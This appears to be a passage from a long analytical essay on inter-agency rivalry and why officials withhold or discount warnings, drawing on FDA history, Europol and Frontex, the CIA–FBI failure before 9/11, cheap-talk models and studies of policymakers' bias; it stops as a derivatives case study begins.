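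The FDA owes much of its reputation to thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe when one of the agency's reviewers, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly declined to approve it in 1960 and 1961 because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Newspapers made Kelsey a heroine in 1962, and Congress strengthened the FDA's control over new drugs the same year. Carpenter argues that officials have since had to defend a reputation for protecting the public. Approving a harmful drug is a visible mistake, but few people notice when a patient dies waiting for a useful one. Patients can change this by organizing. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with wealthier advocacy groups and more press coverage.

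A warning about a drug already on sale is awkward for the FDA, because acting on it casts doubt on the agency's own approval. Carpenter describes the staff who monitored drugs after approval as weaker than the office that had approved them. If concern for its reputation can make an agency resist warnings from its own staff, it should find a rival agency's warnings even harder to accept.

Busuioc (2015), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested whether concern for reputation explains cooperation between agencies by comparing two similar European Union bodies. Europol helps national police forces fight serious cross-border crime, and Frontex helps national border guards control the EU's external frontier. Both work in areas where governments are protective of their sovereignty, both have boards made up almost entirely of national representatives, and neither can force national authorities to cooperate.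 Yet border guards mostly cooperated with Frontex, while police forces were reluctant to cooperate with Europol. Busuioc used legal and policy documents, earlier research and 21 interviews with people who worked for or with the two agencies, including five current or former directors and deputy directors.

National police were slow to put information into Europol's databases and made little use of its joint investigation teams. Secrecy alone cannot explain this, because they did share information with each other. A House of Lords inquiry in 2008 heard that up to 80 per cent of exchanges between countries' liaison offices took place outside Europol's formal systems. Busuioc's explanation is that police officers earn their reputations by solving cases at home. "Who is the hero in law enforcement? It's the guy who solves the case", one respondent told her. An officer who gave Europol a list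 of names and telephone numbers might see Europol announce the arrests three months later.

Europol's leaders tried to win over national police forces by publicising successful operations. Busuioc thinks this may have made things worse, since each success showed those forces how much credit they could lose.

Border guards had more to gain from cooperation. Because most EU countries had abolished checks at their shared borders, one country's failure soon affected others. People who crossed unnoticed into Greece, for example, might later apply for asylum in Sweden or Germany. Border services under heavy pressure also received staff and equipment through Frontex while keeping legal responsibility for their own frontiers. Cooperation therefore helped national services avoid visible failures without making them look replaceable. Busuioc supports this explanation by showing that these services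 became protective too when officials began to consider changes to Frontex that would threaten their unique role, even though their work had not changed.

The comparison is good, but it does not isolate the effect of reputation. Most crime is domestic, so police forces needed Europol less than a border service under pressure needed Frontex. Some officers also had decent reasons for caution. One respondent mentioned the fear that sharing data could ruin an undercover operation, and others said that investigators wanted to keep their cases manageable. Much of the evidence about national police forces' motives comes from people at Europol, who had an interest in blaming those forces. Busuioc accepts that other factors mattered and claims only that reputation was a crucial one.

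### Reacting to another agency's warning

A desire for larger budgets does little to explain why police forces complained that Europol would take the credit. Officials who only wanted more money should welcome a rival's warning whenever it gave them a reason to ask for funds. They would resist mainly when the money was likely to go to the rival, as may happen when two agencies compete for one fund.

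The desire to protect autonomy explains why agencies resist what often follows a warning, such as a joint task force, an outside inspection or an unwanted new duty. It explains less when the agency that receives the warning could act alone. If the food agency in the juice example can order a recall on its own authority, the laboratory's letter hardly threatens its independence. But the letter could still hurt its reputation, because it suggests that the agency missed a poison in a product it had licensed.

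Reputation is therefore the best of the three predictors of resistance to a warning. On this view, officials will resist a warning most when it exposes a mistake in the work they are known for, or when the sender would get the credit for fixing it. They will welcome a warning that saves them from a failure outsiders would blame on them. These predictions are more specific than the claim that agencies guard their turf, and they could prove wrong. They are partly an extrapolation, because Busuioc studied whether authorities would share information and cooperate, not how they judged warnings they received.

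Concern for reputation can also make officials act quickly. Once journalists or legislators know about a warning, ignoring it may harm an agency more than admitting a mistake. A private warning is easier to ignore, since officials may reasonably hope that nobody will ever learn they received it.

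## Why would an agency keep a warning to itself?

An official who spots a danger first can avoid a lot of trouble by not telling other agencies. Nobody takes over the case, claims the credit or asks why it took so long to notice. If the danger never materializes, staying silent usually has no consequences.

The best-known suspected example is the CIA's failure to tell the FBI, early in 2000, that a suspected terrorist it was following had a visa for the United States. He became one of the nineteen hijackers of September 11, 2001. Investigators later went through cables, emails and computer logs from those weeks, so the case is unusually well documented, but it is much less clear why the warning stopped inside the CIA.

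### Motives for silence

The most familiar motive is the desire for credit, which can lead even offices of the same agency to withhold information from each other. Herrera and colleagues take an example from Wilson's *The Investigators*, in which the DEA divided money for undercover drug purchases among its regions according to their earlier arrests. A single network might bring heroin from Mexico to Detroit, dilute it there and sell it in Boston or New York, so six regions had an interest in the case. Each could do better by keeping its leads and informants to itself. The DEA responded by setting up task forces that crossed regional lines, but regional offices were reluctant to lend them their best agents.

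Officials may also want to protect a source or keep control of a case, and these motives are hard to separate. In mid-2000 FBI officers abroad met an informant who knew a lot about al-Qaeda. They spoke none of his languages, so they asked the CIA for help, and the two agencies ran him jointly. The FBI's New York office wanted to use him in criminal cases. CIA officers feared that a trial would expose him and wanted sole control, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006). He remained a joint source. The CIA's concern was reasonable, since an exposed informant is useless and may be killed, but sole control would also have suited an agency that disliked sharing him.

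Unlike the other motives for withholding a warning, fear of exposing a failure grows with time. An official who has held a report for a day can send it with an apology, but one who has held it for three months faces an awkward explanation. A delay that began for an innocent reason can therefore give officials a motive to prolong it.

### Decisions, rules and omissions

Deliberate withholding and accidental omission call for different remedies. *Why Organizations Fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2016) similarly distinguishes people who do not want to act in their organization's interests from people who lack the information to do so. Better incentives might persuade an officer to release a report they are withholding, but would do little if the officer had skimmed the report and not seen why it mattered.

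Secrecy rules complicate this distinction, because an officer can knowingly keep quiet and still be doing what the job requires. FBI agents on loan to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center could read its internal cables, but they needed the CIA's permission to tell their own headquarters what the cables contained, even by telephone. We can therefore infer little about their motives from their silence. It is more useful to ask who could have given permission, and why that person did not.

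### A game about sharing work

Herrera and colleagues' model of turf wars shows how rewards for individual success can lead someone to keep a job that two people would do better. The first person to hold a project, called the originator, can keep it, share it or hand it to a partner. Each player who then has the project decides whether to work on it, which takes effort. A player who works produces output equal to her productivity, a number between 0 and 1, and a player who doesn't work produces nothing.

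Both players receive a payment for every unit of total output, whoever produced it. There is also a prize that grows with total output. An originator who keeps the project to herself gets the whole prize, but one who shares the project has to compete with her partner for it. If she produces *x* and her partner produces *y*, her chance of winning is (*x* − *y* + 1)/2. In the laboratory version, the players instead split the prize in proportion to their chances of winning.

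For example, the originator's productivity might be 0.75 and her partner's 0.95, and working costs each player 220 points. The prize is worth 361 points per unit of output and the common payment only 9.5. If they share the project and both work, total output is 1.70 and the originator gets 40 per cent of the prize. After the cost of her effort, she earns about 42 points. If she keeps the project, output is only 0.75, but she gets the whole prize and earns about 58. So she keeps it, although this cuts the pair's joint earnings from 206 points to 65. If the prize falls to 304 points and the common payment rises to 38, she earns about 51 by sharing and 37 by keeping, so she shares.

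A stronger originator, with a productivity of 0.95, would share even at the larger prize because she could expect half of a much bigger total. A weak one would share because she could produce little alone. Turf wars come from originators of middling productivity, who can manage alone but would probably lose a contest.

The researchers tested this with 192 people at Columbia University in 2013. Each person played 60 rounds with randomly changing partners. They varied the originator's productivity and the size of the prize, but kept the total reward per unit of output constant. Originators of middling productivity kept the project in 84 per cent of rounds at the largest prize, but in at most 8 per cent at the three smaller prizes. Less productive and more productive originators kept it in at most 9 per cent of rounds at any prize. Pairs earned 31 per cent of the most that any pair could earn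 when the model predicted a turf war, and 89 per cent when it predicted collaboration.

Players often did not bother to work when the prize was very small, so shrinking it as far as possible did not solve the problem. The results suggest that some reward for individual success is useful, but harmful when individual success is almost the only thing rewarded.

The experiment leaves out much of what happens between agencies. Its players knew how productive their partners were, could not make deals, and never knew whether they would meet again. Agencies deal with each other for years and can return favours or take revenge. Keeping the project also makes sense only if the originator can do something with it alone. The CIA could have suspects watched in Malaysia, but following them inside the United States was the FBI's job. Under the model, the CIA would therefore have had some reason to keep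 a case to itself while the suspects were in Asia, and much less once it knew one of them had flown to Los Angeles.

Garicano and Posner's *Intelligence Failures* (2005) applied organizational economics to the September 11 attacks and to the mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein had kept weapons of mass destruction. Herrera and colleagues contrast their model with Garicano and Posner's view that turf wars are a form of "influence activities", an economists' term for the effort people put into swaying their superiors' decisions instead of doing productive work. On this view, an agency might hold back a report so that it can present the finding to the president itself. A president who gives money and authority to whoever impresses him would encourage hoarding, and fixed rules for dividing budgets might reduce it. In Herrera and colleagues' game, there is no superior to impress because the prize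 depends only on output.

The Iraq case also shows a risk of sharing, since a mistaken report can look better supported than it is when several agencies pass it to each other.

### What the CIA knew and what the FBI heard

The Joint Inquiry Staff of the congressional investigation reported in 2002 that three of the nineteen hijackers had come to the attention of American intelligence agencies before the September 11 attacks. They were Khalid al-Mihdhar, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Hazmi's brother Salim, and all three were on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

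In late 1999 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, learned that several members of an "operational cadre" planned to meet in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. It told both the CIA and the FBI. One of them, Mihdhar, arrived on January 5, 2000. The CIA obtained a copy of his Saudi passport, which contained a multiple-entry US visa, and learned that he had given New York as his destination.

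In their account, the Justice Department inspectors gave the officials invented first names. "Dwight", an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit, read the cables about the visa and at about 9:30 one morning began drafting a formal report to FBI headquarters and the New York office. At about four that afternoon "Michelle", a CIA desk officer, added a note asking him to "hold off" for now, on the instructions of "John", the unit's CIA deputy chief. About three hours later, a cable went out to several CIA stations in which Michelle had written that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI. The following week Dwight emailed John to ask whether the report was "a no go" or whether he should remake it. The inspectors found no reply, and the draft was still in the computer system in mid-February.

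The FBI did receive some of the information. "James", a CIA officer working at FBI headquarters, briefed one FBI supervisor on Mihdhar's travels during the night of January 5 and another the next morning. He then emailed colleagues a record of exactly what he had told the supervisors, in case the FBI later complained that he had left something out. The email does not mention the visa, although James had opened Dwight's draft and three cables about the visa.

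Mihdhar and Hazmi flew to Bangkok on January 8, and the CIA lost track of them. A week later they landed in Los Angeles, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Attack Looms*. In early March CIA officers in Bangkok reported Hazmi's flight to headquarters, and one office replied that it had read the cable "with interest". The inspectors found no sign that anyone told the FBI.

| Information | When the CIA had it | When FBI headquarters had it |
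|---|---|---|
| Suspected operatives planned to meet in Malaysia | Around the start of January 2000 | Around the same time, from the NSA |
| Mihdhar had arrived and was meeting other suspects | Early January 2000 | January 6, 2000 |
| Mihdhar had a US visa | Early January 2000 | August 2001 |
| Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | March 2000 | August 2001 |

The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) counted 50 to 60 people who had read at least one of six cables about the two men's travel between January and March 2000. They included managers, junior staff, analysts, overseas officers, and people on loan from the FBI and the NSA. The information had spread widely inside the CIA, but the count doesn't measure how many readers understood it. The FBI agents at the CIA told the Justice Department inspectors that they often only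 skimmed the cables they opened.

The two inspectors general disagree about whether the FBI learned of the visa at the time. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that it did not. The two supervisors whom James briefed said they would have recognised the importance of a visa, and a search of FBI files found no copy of the travel documents. The CIA Office of Inspector General could not confirm whether anyone had passed on the information. The Justice Department's conclusion seems better supported, because the only evidence against it is Michelle's cable, and she could not remember who had told her about the documents.

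### Signs of rivalry

Relations between the bin Laden unit and the FBI were poor. When the FBI sent "Eric" to be one of the unit's deputy chiefs in 1999, an FBI assistant director told him he needed to repair the unit's relationship with the New York office. Eric said he "walked into a buzz saw" of hostility from CIA staff towards the FBI people there. He had not experienced anything like it in another section of the same centre.

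Berg (2013) summarises a common explanation of the attacks, in which rewards for stopping a threat led to "turf issues" and too little sharing. Reformers emphasised the lack of sharing when they argued for the Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 agencies. The explanation may still be right, but it was convenient for them because it supported merging agencies.

Rivalry does not explain other evidence well. Between July 1999 and September 10, 2001, the bin Laden unit sent out more than 1,000 formal reports, over one a day, most of them to the FBI. James briefed two FBI supervisors although neither was an official contact for the CIA. The unit clearly had no general policy of withholding information, though an agency could still send routine reports and keep back the one it cared about.

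The CIA also failed to ask the State Department to put either man on its watchlist, which might have stopped them at the border. The State Department was not competing with the CIA to catch terrorists, so this failure suggests carelessness more than a grudge against the FBI. Still, an officer who wanted to keep the FBI away from the case might also have avoided a watchlist entry that would have drawn attention to it. But the CIA inspectors found that the whole watchlisting programme barely functioned, which a wish to hide two suspects from the FBI would not explain.

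### The wall between intelligence and criminal cases

Many people instead blame "the wall", a set of restrictions on contact between intelligence investigators and criminal investigators. A 1978 law allowed the government to wiretap suspected foreign agents under looser conditions than in ordinary criminal cases. Officials worried that prosecutors would use these wiretaps to get around the stricter rules. In 1995 the Justice Department limited what intelligence investigators could tell prosecutors, and many FBI staff came to believe that they could not talk freely to the bureau's own criminal investigators either.

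The wall does not explain why Dwight's report stayed in the computer. The CIA could lawfully tell the FBI about a visa, and it did so in August 2001 without any change in the law. The note asking Dwight to hold off does not mention a legal problem.

The restrictions mattered more in 2001. FBI agents in New York were then investigating the October 2000 bombing of the USS *Cole*, an American warship, in Yemen. On June 11 they met CIA staff and an analyst from FBI headquarters, who showed them photographs from Malaysia. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on that summer, the FBI analyst believed that restrictions on NSA reports prevented her from telling the criminal investigators more about Mihdhar. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about the visa but did not mention it. He later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information.

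On August 22 CIA staff told an analyst at FBI headquarters about the visa and Mihdhar's latest entry into the country, on July 4. A week later the New York office opened an intelligence investigation to find him. A criminal agent there asked to join the search, and headquarters refused because of the wall. The Commission concluded that the people involved had misunderstood the rules, which allowed criminal agents to look for Mihdhar as part of the *Cole* case. This mistake kept experienced agents out of the search even after the CIA had shared the warning.

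### Workload and organization

The CIA Office of Inspector General blamed the watchlisting failure on excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and bad management. Most officers in the bin Laden unit lacked the experience and training they needed. The draft report also arrived at a very busy time, when both agencies feared attacks around the new year and had called in extra staff. An overworked officer could plausibly have put the draft aside for a few hours and then forgotten it.

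This explanation is weaker for the first few hours, because Dwight had already written the report and someone acted to stop it. According to the CIA inspectors, the report was "apparently" not sent because its format was wrong or it needed editing. Dwight's offer to remake it fits their account, but he also suggested it might be "a no go", which implies he thought someone might have decided against sending it at all.

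Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007) gives the broadest organizational explanation. She counted 23 occasions when the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the September 11 plot, and argued that weaknesses in their structure, culture and incentives explain most of the missed opportunities. In her view, both agencies had adapted too little to terrorism after the Cold War.

The FBI made little use even of information that no other agency had kept from it, which supports her. In San Diego, Hazmi and Mihdhar lived under their own names, and Hazmi was in the telephone directory. In May 2000 they rented rooms from an FBI informant. The FBI handler said the informant had told him about two Saudi boarders called Nawaf and Khalid, but he had never followed up to learn their surnames. The FBI also did not enter what James had told it about the Malaysia meetings into any searchable system.

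Zegart's count cannot measure how much rivalry mattered. Several of the 23 occasions concern the same two men, and the occasions stand out partly because we know what happened later. Her categories also overlap with rivalry. If an agency promotes people for cases they solve themselves, a researcher could accurately describe the resulting secrecy as either the product of a bad incentive or a turf war.

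### What nobody remembers

The record shows that someone in the bin Laden unit stopped Dwight's report on the day he wrote it, so the delay began with a decision. It is not known whether the months of silence that followed were also deliberate. Officers may have chosen never to send the report, or they may have meant to hold it only "for now" and nobody returned to it. The March cable about Hazmi's flight looks more like an omission, since there is no sign that anyone drafted a report to the FBI.

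The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General could not determine why the report was not sent. Dwight, Michelle and John all told investigators that they did not remember the report. The investigators had no authority over the CIA and could not search its databases themselves. They discovered the draft only in February 2004, when they noticed its title in a list of documents that FBI staff had opened.

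The CIA inspectors had better access to the agency, but people they criticised disputed their work. A declassified *Joint Response to OIG Report* claimed to have found serious problems in almost every charge it could check. In 2005 the CIA's director, Porter Goss, refused to set up the disciplinary board the inspectors recommended. His successor, Michael Hayden, upheld that decision in 2007. His statement, reproduced by Small Wars Journal, stressed that misconduct had never been in question. The inspectors had found no misconduct, but an officer can hold back a report out of jealousy without breaking a law, so that finding does not rule out rivalry.

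The most direct evidence of a turf motive came later, from Mark Rossini, an FBI agent who had worked in the bin Laden unit. He told James Bamford for *The Shadow Factory* (2008) that a CIA officer had refused to let him alert the FBI. By his account, she said that the next attack would come in South-East Asia and that the matter was outside the FBI's jurisdiction. If so, she was defending the CIA's turf, but she was also honestly mistaken about where the danger was. Rossini's account is hard to rely on, because all four FBI staff who were in the unit in January 2000 had told the inspectors that they did not recall knowing about the visa.

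Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator at the time, has suggested that the CIA was trying to recruit the two men as informants and wanted to keep the operation secret. He had no direct evidence, and George Tenet, the CIA director in 2000, rejected the idea. If Clarke were right, the motive would be closer to protecting sources than to winning credit. The note on the draft names the deputy chief but gives no reason for his instruction, so it can't be used to choose between these accounts.

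## Why would an agency discount a warning from a rival?

An agency may receive a rival's warning and still not act on it. Suppose the laboratory in the juice example sends its finding to the food agency the same day. Officials there may give it little weight because of who sent it. They may suspect the laboratory of exaggerating, they may have something to lose if the warning is right, or the letter may not fit the way they normally handle reports. These reasons are hard to tell apart from outside because the juice stays on sale in every case, but only the suspicion of exaggeration concerns whether the warning is likely to be true.

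### When doubt is reasonable

Suppose that 2 per cent of suspicious juice samples are dangerous, and that the laboratory warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 samples, 20 are dangerous and lead to 18 warnings, while the 980 harmless ones lead to 98. So 18 of the 116 warnings, or about 15.5 per cent, are correct.

Now suppose the food agency's chemists think that the laboratory, which wants a bigger testing budget, would raise the alarm over 40 per cent of harmless samples. They would expect 392 false warnings alongside the same 18 correct ones. A warning would then raise their estimate of the chance of danger from 2 per cent to only about 4.4 per cent.

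This difference can determine whether the agency orders a recall. If a recall costs 1 million and leaving dangerous juice on sale costs 10 million, a recall is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 10 per cent. Chemists who trust the laboratory would order a recall that chemists who distrust it would not, even if neither group cared about turf.

However, 4.4 per cent is more than double the original risk. If the chemists ran an independent test that detected 90 per cent of dangerous juice and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of safe juice, a positive result would raise the chance of danger to about 29 per cent. Distrust of the laboratory is therefore a good reason to postpone a recall for a day or two, but the chemists should still test the juice.

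A sender known to favour strong action also has trouble explaining how serious a danger is. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Crawford and Sobel modelled a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Talking costs the sender nothing, and the receiver cannot check the report. They showed that in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Even at its most informative, such a report conveys less as the two sides' interests diverge. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected part of the proof but confirmed the theorem about ranges.)

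In their standard example, applied to the juice, the danger *m* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The food agency chooses a response *y* and wants it to equal *m*. The laboratory wants a response that is *b* points stronger. The food agency's loss is (*y* − *m*)² and the laboratory's is (*y* − *m* − *b*)².

Suppose *b* is 10. If the chemists believed the laboratory's exact figures, the laboratory would add 10 to each. The chemists would learn to subtract 10, and the laboratory would then add more. But the laboratory can credibly report whether the danger is below or above 30. The chemists respond to "below 30" with 15 and to "above 30" with 65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 30, the laboratory wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers 15 when the danger is lower and 65 when the danger is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

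If *b* is only 5, the laboratory can credibly use three ranges, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. If *b* is 25 or more, its reports carry no information.

The ranges are widest at the top of the scale. When *b* is 10, a danger of 95 gets the same response as a danger of 35, so the laboratory's known preference for strong action does the most harm in the worst emergencies. That preference also hurts the laboratory, whose average loss is about 408, compared with 100 if it could commit to reporting the exact truth.

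*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) models a receiver that has some imperfect information of its own and finds that this can make the sender's report less informative. One plausible reason is that a sender feels freer to exaggerate if it expects the receiver's own information to moderate the response.

Crawford and Sobel's model applies best where the receiver has to take the sender's word, as with an expert's hunch or a report from a secret source. In 1962, CIA officers expected others to dismiss a report about Cuba as CIA alarmism, so they let the Defense Intelligence Agency relay it. The laboratory depends less on being believed because it can send the food agency the bottle.

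### When a warning is costly to accept

An official may believe a warning and still resist it. The chemists who trust the laboratory put the chance of danger at 15.5 per cent. To recall the juice, their director would have to admit that her inspectors had passed a contaminated product. If she minds this as much as the million that a recall costs, she will act only when the chance of danger exceeds 20 per cent. She therefore leaves the juice on sale, although her estimate of the danger has not changed.

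Acting on the result may also weaken the agency's authority, if it means accepting the laboratory's right to test juice. Or an agency may face both problems, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did in 2008, when another regulator wanted a lower rating for Washington Mutual, a bank the office had supervised for years.

The best experimental evidence for this mechanism comes from research on business ideas. *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) found that people tended to avoid good ideas from rivals in their own organization and to pursue good ideas from rivals at a competitor. They expected to lose more status by using an internal rival's idea, and therefore valued it less. The pattern weakened after self-affirmation, an exercise in which people think about their own values or strengths. This suggests that people were protecting their self-esteem, since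 the exercise didn't change the quality of the ideas.

Another agency could count as either an internal or an external rival. The laboratory and the food agency are separate organizations, but they work for the same government and want the same testing money, so they may be more like two colleagues competing for a promotion than like two companies. Studies of companies also conflict on external rivals. Hussinger and Wastyn found that knowledge from competitors was particularly likely to provoke resistance inside a firm, according to the summary in Hannen, Antons and colleagues' *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (2019).

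"Not-invented-here syndrome" is a negative attitude to knowledge from outside one's own group. Hannen and colleagues describe a German engineering association that advertised six technical problems its member companies had not solved. Outsiders sent in nearly 20 proposals for each, many of them feasible, and the companies adopted none. Firms can have good reasons to reject outside ideas, such as cost, patents or incompatible technology, but these companies' developers insisted on designing their own solutions.

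The same researchers surveyed 565 research and development projects. Staff with this attitude used less outside knowledge, and their projects were less successful. But staff with the attitude who habitually considered other people's points of view used about as much outside knowledge as colleagues without it. The survey can't establish that this habit caused the difference. Weissenberger-Eibl and Hampel have stronger evidence from a field experiment with 1,097 employees of a multinational. The bias was greater among people who identified strongly with their organization, and it disappeared when the researchers encouraged employees to think of outsiders as members of a shared group. That may be harder between two agencies with separate budgets and a long history of conflict.

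### When nobody weighs the warning at all

The food agency might begin a recall only when it receives a sealed product sample with a form listing everyone who has handled it. The laboratory's letter is about blood samples, so the post room sends it to the unit that answers letters from the public. The staff there send a polite reply and no recall begins, even though none of them thinks the laboratory is unreliable or worries about the agency's reputation.

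Officials who follow a routine for handling warnings would treat the same letter the same way whoever sent it. But rivals are more likely to use the wrong channel. When agencies are on good terms, their staff know each other, and someone would phone to explain which form to use. A specialist from another field may have no such contact. In 1999, for example, a New York zoo pathologist tried to interest a human-health agency in dying birds during the first American outbreak of West Nile virus.

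Information can also get lost after it reaches the right person, as the CIA's briefings on Mihdhar did at the FBI in January 2000.

Groups can become less open to outsiders without any quarrel. Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, studied 50 research and development groups. The published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), reports that performance improved until members had worked together for about a year and a half on average, then levelled off, and had fallen noticeably by five years. The best explanation was that members talked less to each other and to important outside sources. The study followed engineers in one large laboratory and did not assign them to groups at random, so it is only suggestive about government, but a settled team of inspectors could easily lose touch with outsiders in the same way.

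### How people treat advice

People give other people's opinions too little weight even when no rival is involved. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, named this "egocentric discounting" and examined it in three studies. *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgements. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for other people's. The food agency's chemists remember why they licensed the juice, but they have only a one-page letter from the laboratory.

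Adding advisers helps less than it should. Yaniv (2012) notes that people give outside opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. This can make their judgments much less accurate than they could be. Suppose nine agencies have independent and equally good estimates of a danger. Averaging all nine cuts the expected squared error to a ninth of what a single estimate would give. An agency that gives its own estimate 70 per cent of the weight and divides the rest equally among the other eight cuts it by only about half.

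*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends some discounting of advice. People in advice experiments would do better if they took more of it, but they bring habits from ordinary life, where trusting too much can be disastrous. A government agency has even more reason to be careful, because some of its advisers are competing for its budget.

Officials probably discount warnings from friendly agencies as well as from rivals, so it is useful for researchers to compare how they treat the two. If chemists gave a rival laboratory's letter less weight than their own opinion, that is not by itself evidence of turf rivalry.

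### How officials read unwelcome evidence

Officials also misread figures that contradict their views. For *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Each person saw a table of results and was asked which conclusion it supported. The researchers picked numbers that would mislead anyone who compared only the totals. For instance, more people might recover with a skin cream than without it only because more people in the study used it.

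When the table was about skin cream, 65 per cent of staff chose the right conclusion, but only 45 per cent did, which is worse than guessing, when the same numbers were about whether raising the minimum wage helps the poor. Staff with extreme views on inequality were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to read unwelcome figures correctly, a modest effect and much smaller than the 20-point gap between the two topics. The minimum-wage version may also have been harder because, unlike the skin-cream version, it didn't include an explanation of why a comparison group was needed.

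Discussion seemed to help. In a follow-up, 81 of the department's economists answered alone in the morning, and most answered again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy improved by 12 per cent, though having a second try may also have helped. According to a World Bank brief, discussion also eliminated sunk-cost bias, the tendency to persist with a project because of what one has already spent on it. An agency's reluctance to reconsider an approval may be a similar mistake.

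In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) expected that giving 954 Danish politicians more evidence would weaken the influence of their earlier attitudes, but the extra evidence strengthened that influence.

Making politicians explain themselves may also backfire. In an experiment, 889 Danish city councillors saw user satisfaction figures for a public and a private supplier of elder care and had to identify the better one. They had an estimated 57 per cent chance of answering correctly if the answer went strongly against their views, and a 92 per cent chance if it strongly supported them. When councillors knew they would have to justify their answer to somebody who disagreed, those chances were 44 and 98 per cent. The change came from experienced councillors, who had perhaps learned to treat such a request as a call to defend their position. Ordinary Danes became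 somewhat less biased under the same requirement, though the evidence for that was weaker. An agency head who expects to defend a decision before a legislature may react as the councillors did, although civil servants are not politicians. Requiring agencies to explain in writing why they rejected a warning could therefore entrench the rejection.

A warning is bad news, and officials seem to give bad news less weight than good. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) interviewed 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment, saw new results that were better or worse than they had expected, and estimated again. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the new results and 1 means adopting them completely, participants gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news. Among answers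 between 0 and 1, the difference was only 0.08 and could have been due to chance. The bias did not differ significantly between the three groups.

People also paid too little attention to how precise the results were, although this was less clear in some tests. They did better when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. Writing "six patients and one bottle" in its letter might therefore help the laboratory show the chemists how strong the evidence is.

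Officials can still value outside evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that municipal policymakers in Brazil were willing to pay to learn the results of research. But those results came from academics who were not competing for anyone's job. None of these experiments gave an agency a warning from a rival, or changed the name of the sending agency while keeping the evidence the same. They show that officials discount advice and misread unwelcome figures, but not how much worse this gets when the sender is a competitor.

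### Telling doubt from turf protection

Officials rarely admit to protecting turf, so what changes their response is more useful evidence than the reasons they give. The juice example suggests three comparisons.

| What happens next | If officials doubted the laboratory | If they were protecting themselves | If the warning did not fit their routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory hands over the bottle for testing | They test it and act on the result | They put off the test or dispute the result | They act only if the bottle reaches the right office |
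| A university with nothing to gain reports the same finding | They take it more seriously | They still resist if they fear embarrassment, but not if they feared only losing authority to the laboratory | They ignore it unless the university uses the usual channel |
| The laboratory sends the finding again on the proper form | They remain doubtful | They still resist, and may ask for another form | They process it normally |

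The bottle offers the best of these tests because the agency can check the juice itself without having to trust the laboratory. Officials who only doubt the laboratory should want to examine the bottle, but they may prefer not to know the result if they already suspect that the juice is poisoned and dread having to admit it. A lack of staff could also delay the test, so it helps to check how quickly the agency tests samples from other senders.

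How an agency treats warnings that embarrass another agency can also help show whether it distrusts the rival that issued them. If the chemists readily believe the laboratory when it reports a fault at the customs service, they can't think the laboratory very unreliable.

Sincere doubt can still be unjustified. The aid officials who misread the minimum-wage table were presumably not lying, and a director who has something to lose may persuade herself that the laboratory always exaggerates. To see whether her doubt was justified, an investigator could count the laboratory's earlier warnings and find out how many were false. If it had raised the alarm over only 10 per cent of harmless samples, the chemists had no good reason to assume 40. But if the food agency filed those earlier warnings without testing anything, it cannot know how often the laboratory was wrong.

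## Did rivalry delay action on derivatives, Washington Mutual and West Nile virus?

In each of these American cases, people in one organization raised a concern and officials in another resisted it. People often blame turf for the fights over derivatives and Washington Mutual, and they usually describe West Nile as a case of experts ignoring a zoo pathologist. The surviving records are detailed enough to test these explanations.

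### Derivatives, 1998

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are derivatives traded on exchanges. By 1998 banks were also arranging enormous numbers of derivatives privately, or "over the counter". Many were swaps. In a simple swap, a company pays a bank a fixed rate of interest and receives a rate that moves with the market. No agency oversaw the private market as a whole, so it was hard to tell who would be in financial trouble if a large dealer could not pay.

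Brooksley Born, who had chaired the CFTC since 1996, thought this was dangerous. Some customers had already lost heavily, including Procter & Gamble, which lost more than $100 million on swaps in 1994. On May 7, 1998, the CFTC issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a concept release, in which an agency asks for comments before it proposes any rule. The release was part of a wider effort to update the agency's oversight. In it, the CFTC asked whether dealers should hold capital against losses, keep certain records and tell their customers more. It also pointed to a gap in supervision but did not predict a particular collapse.

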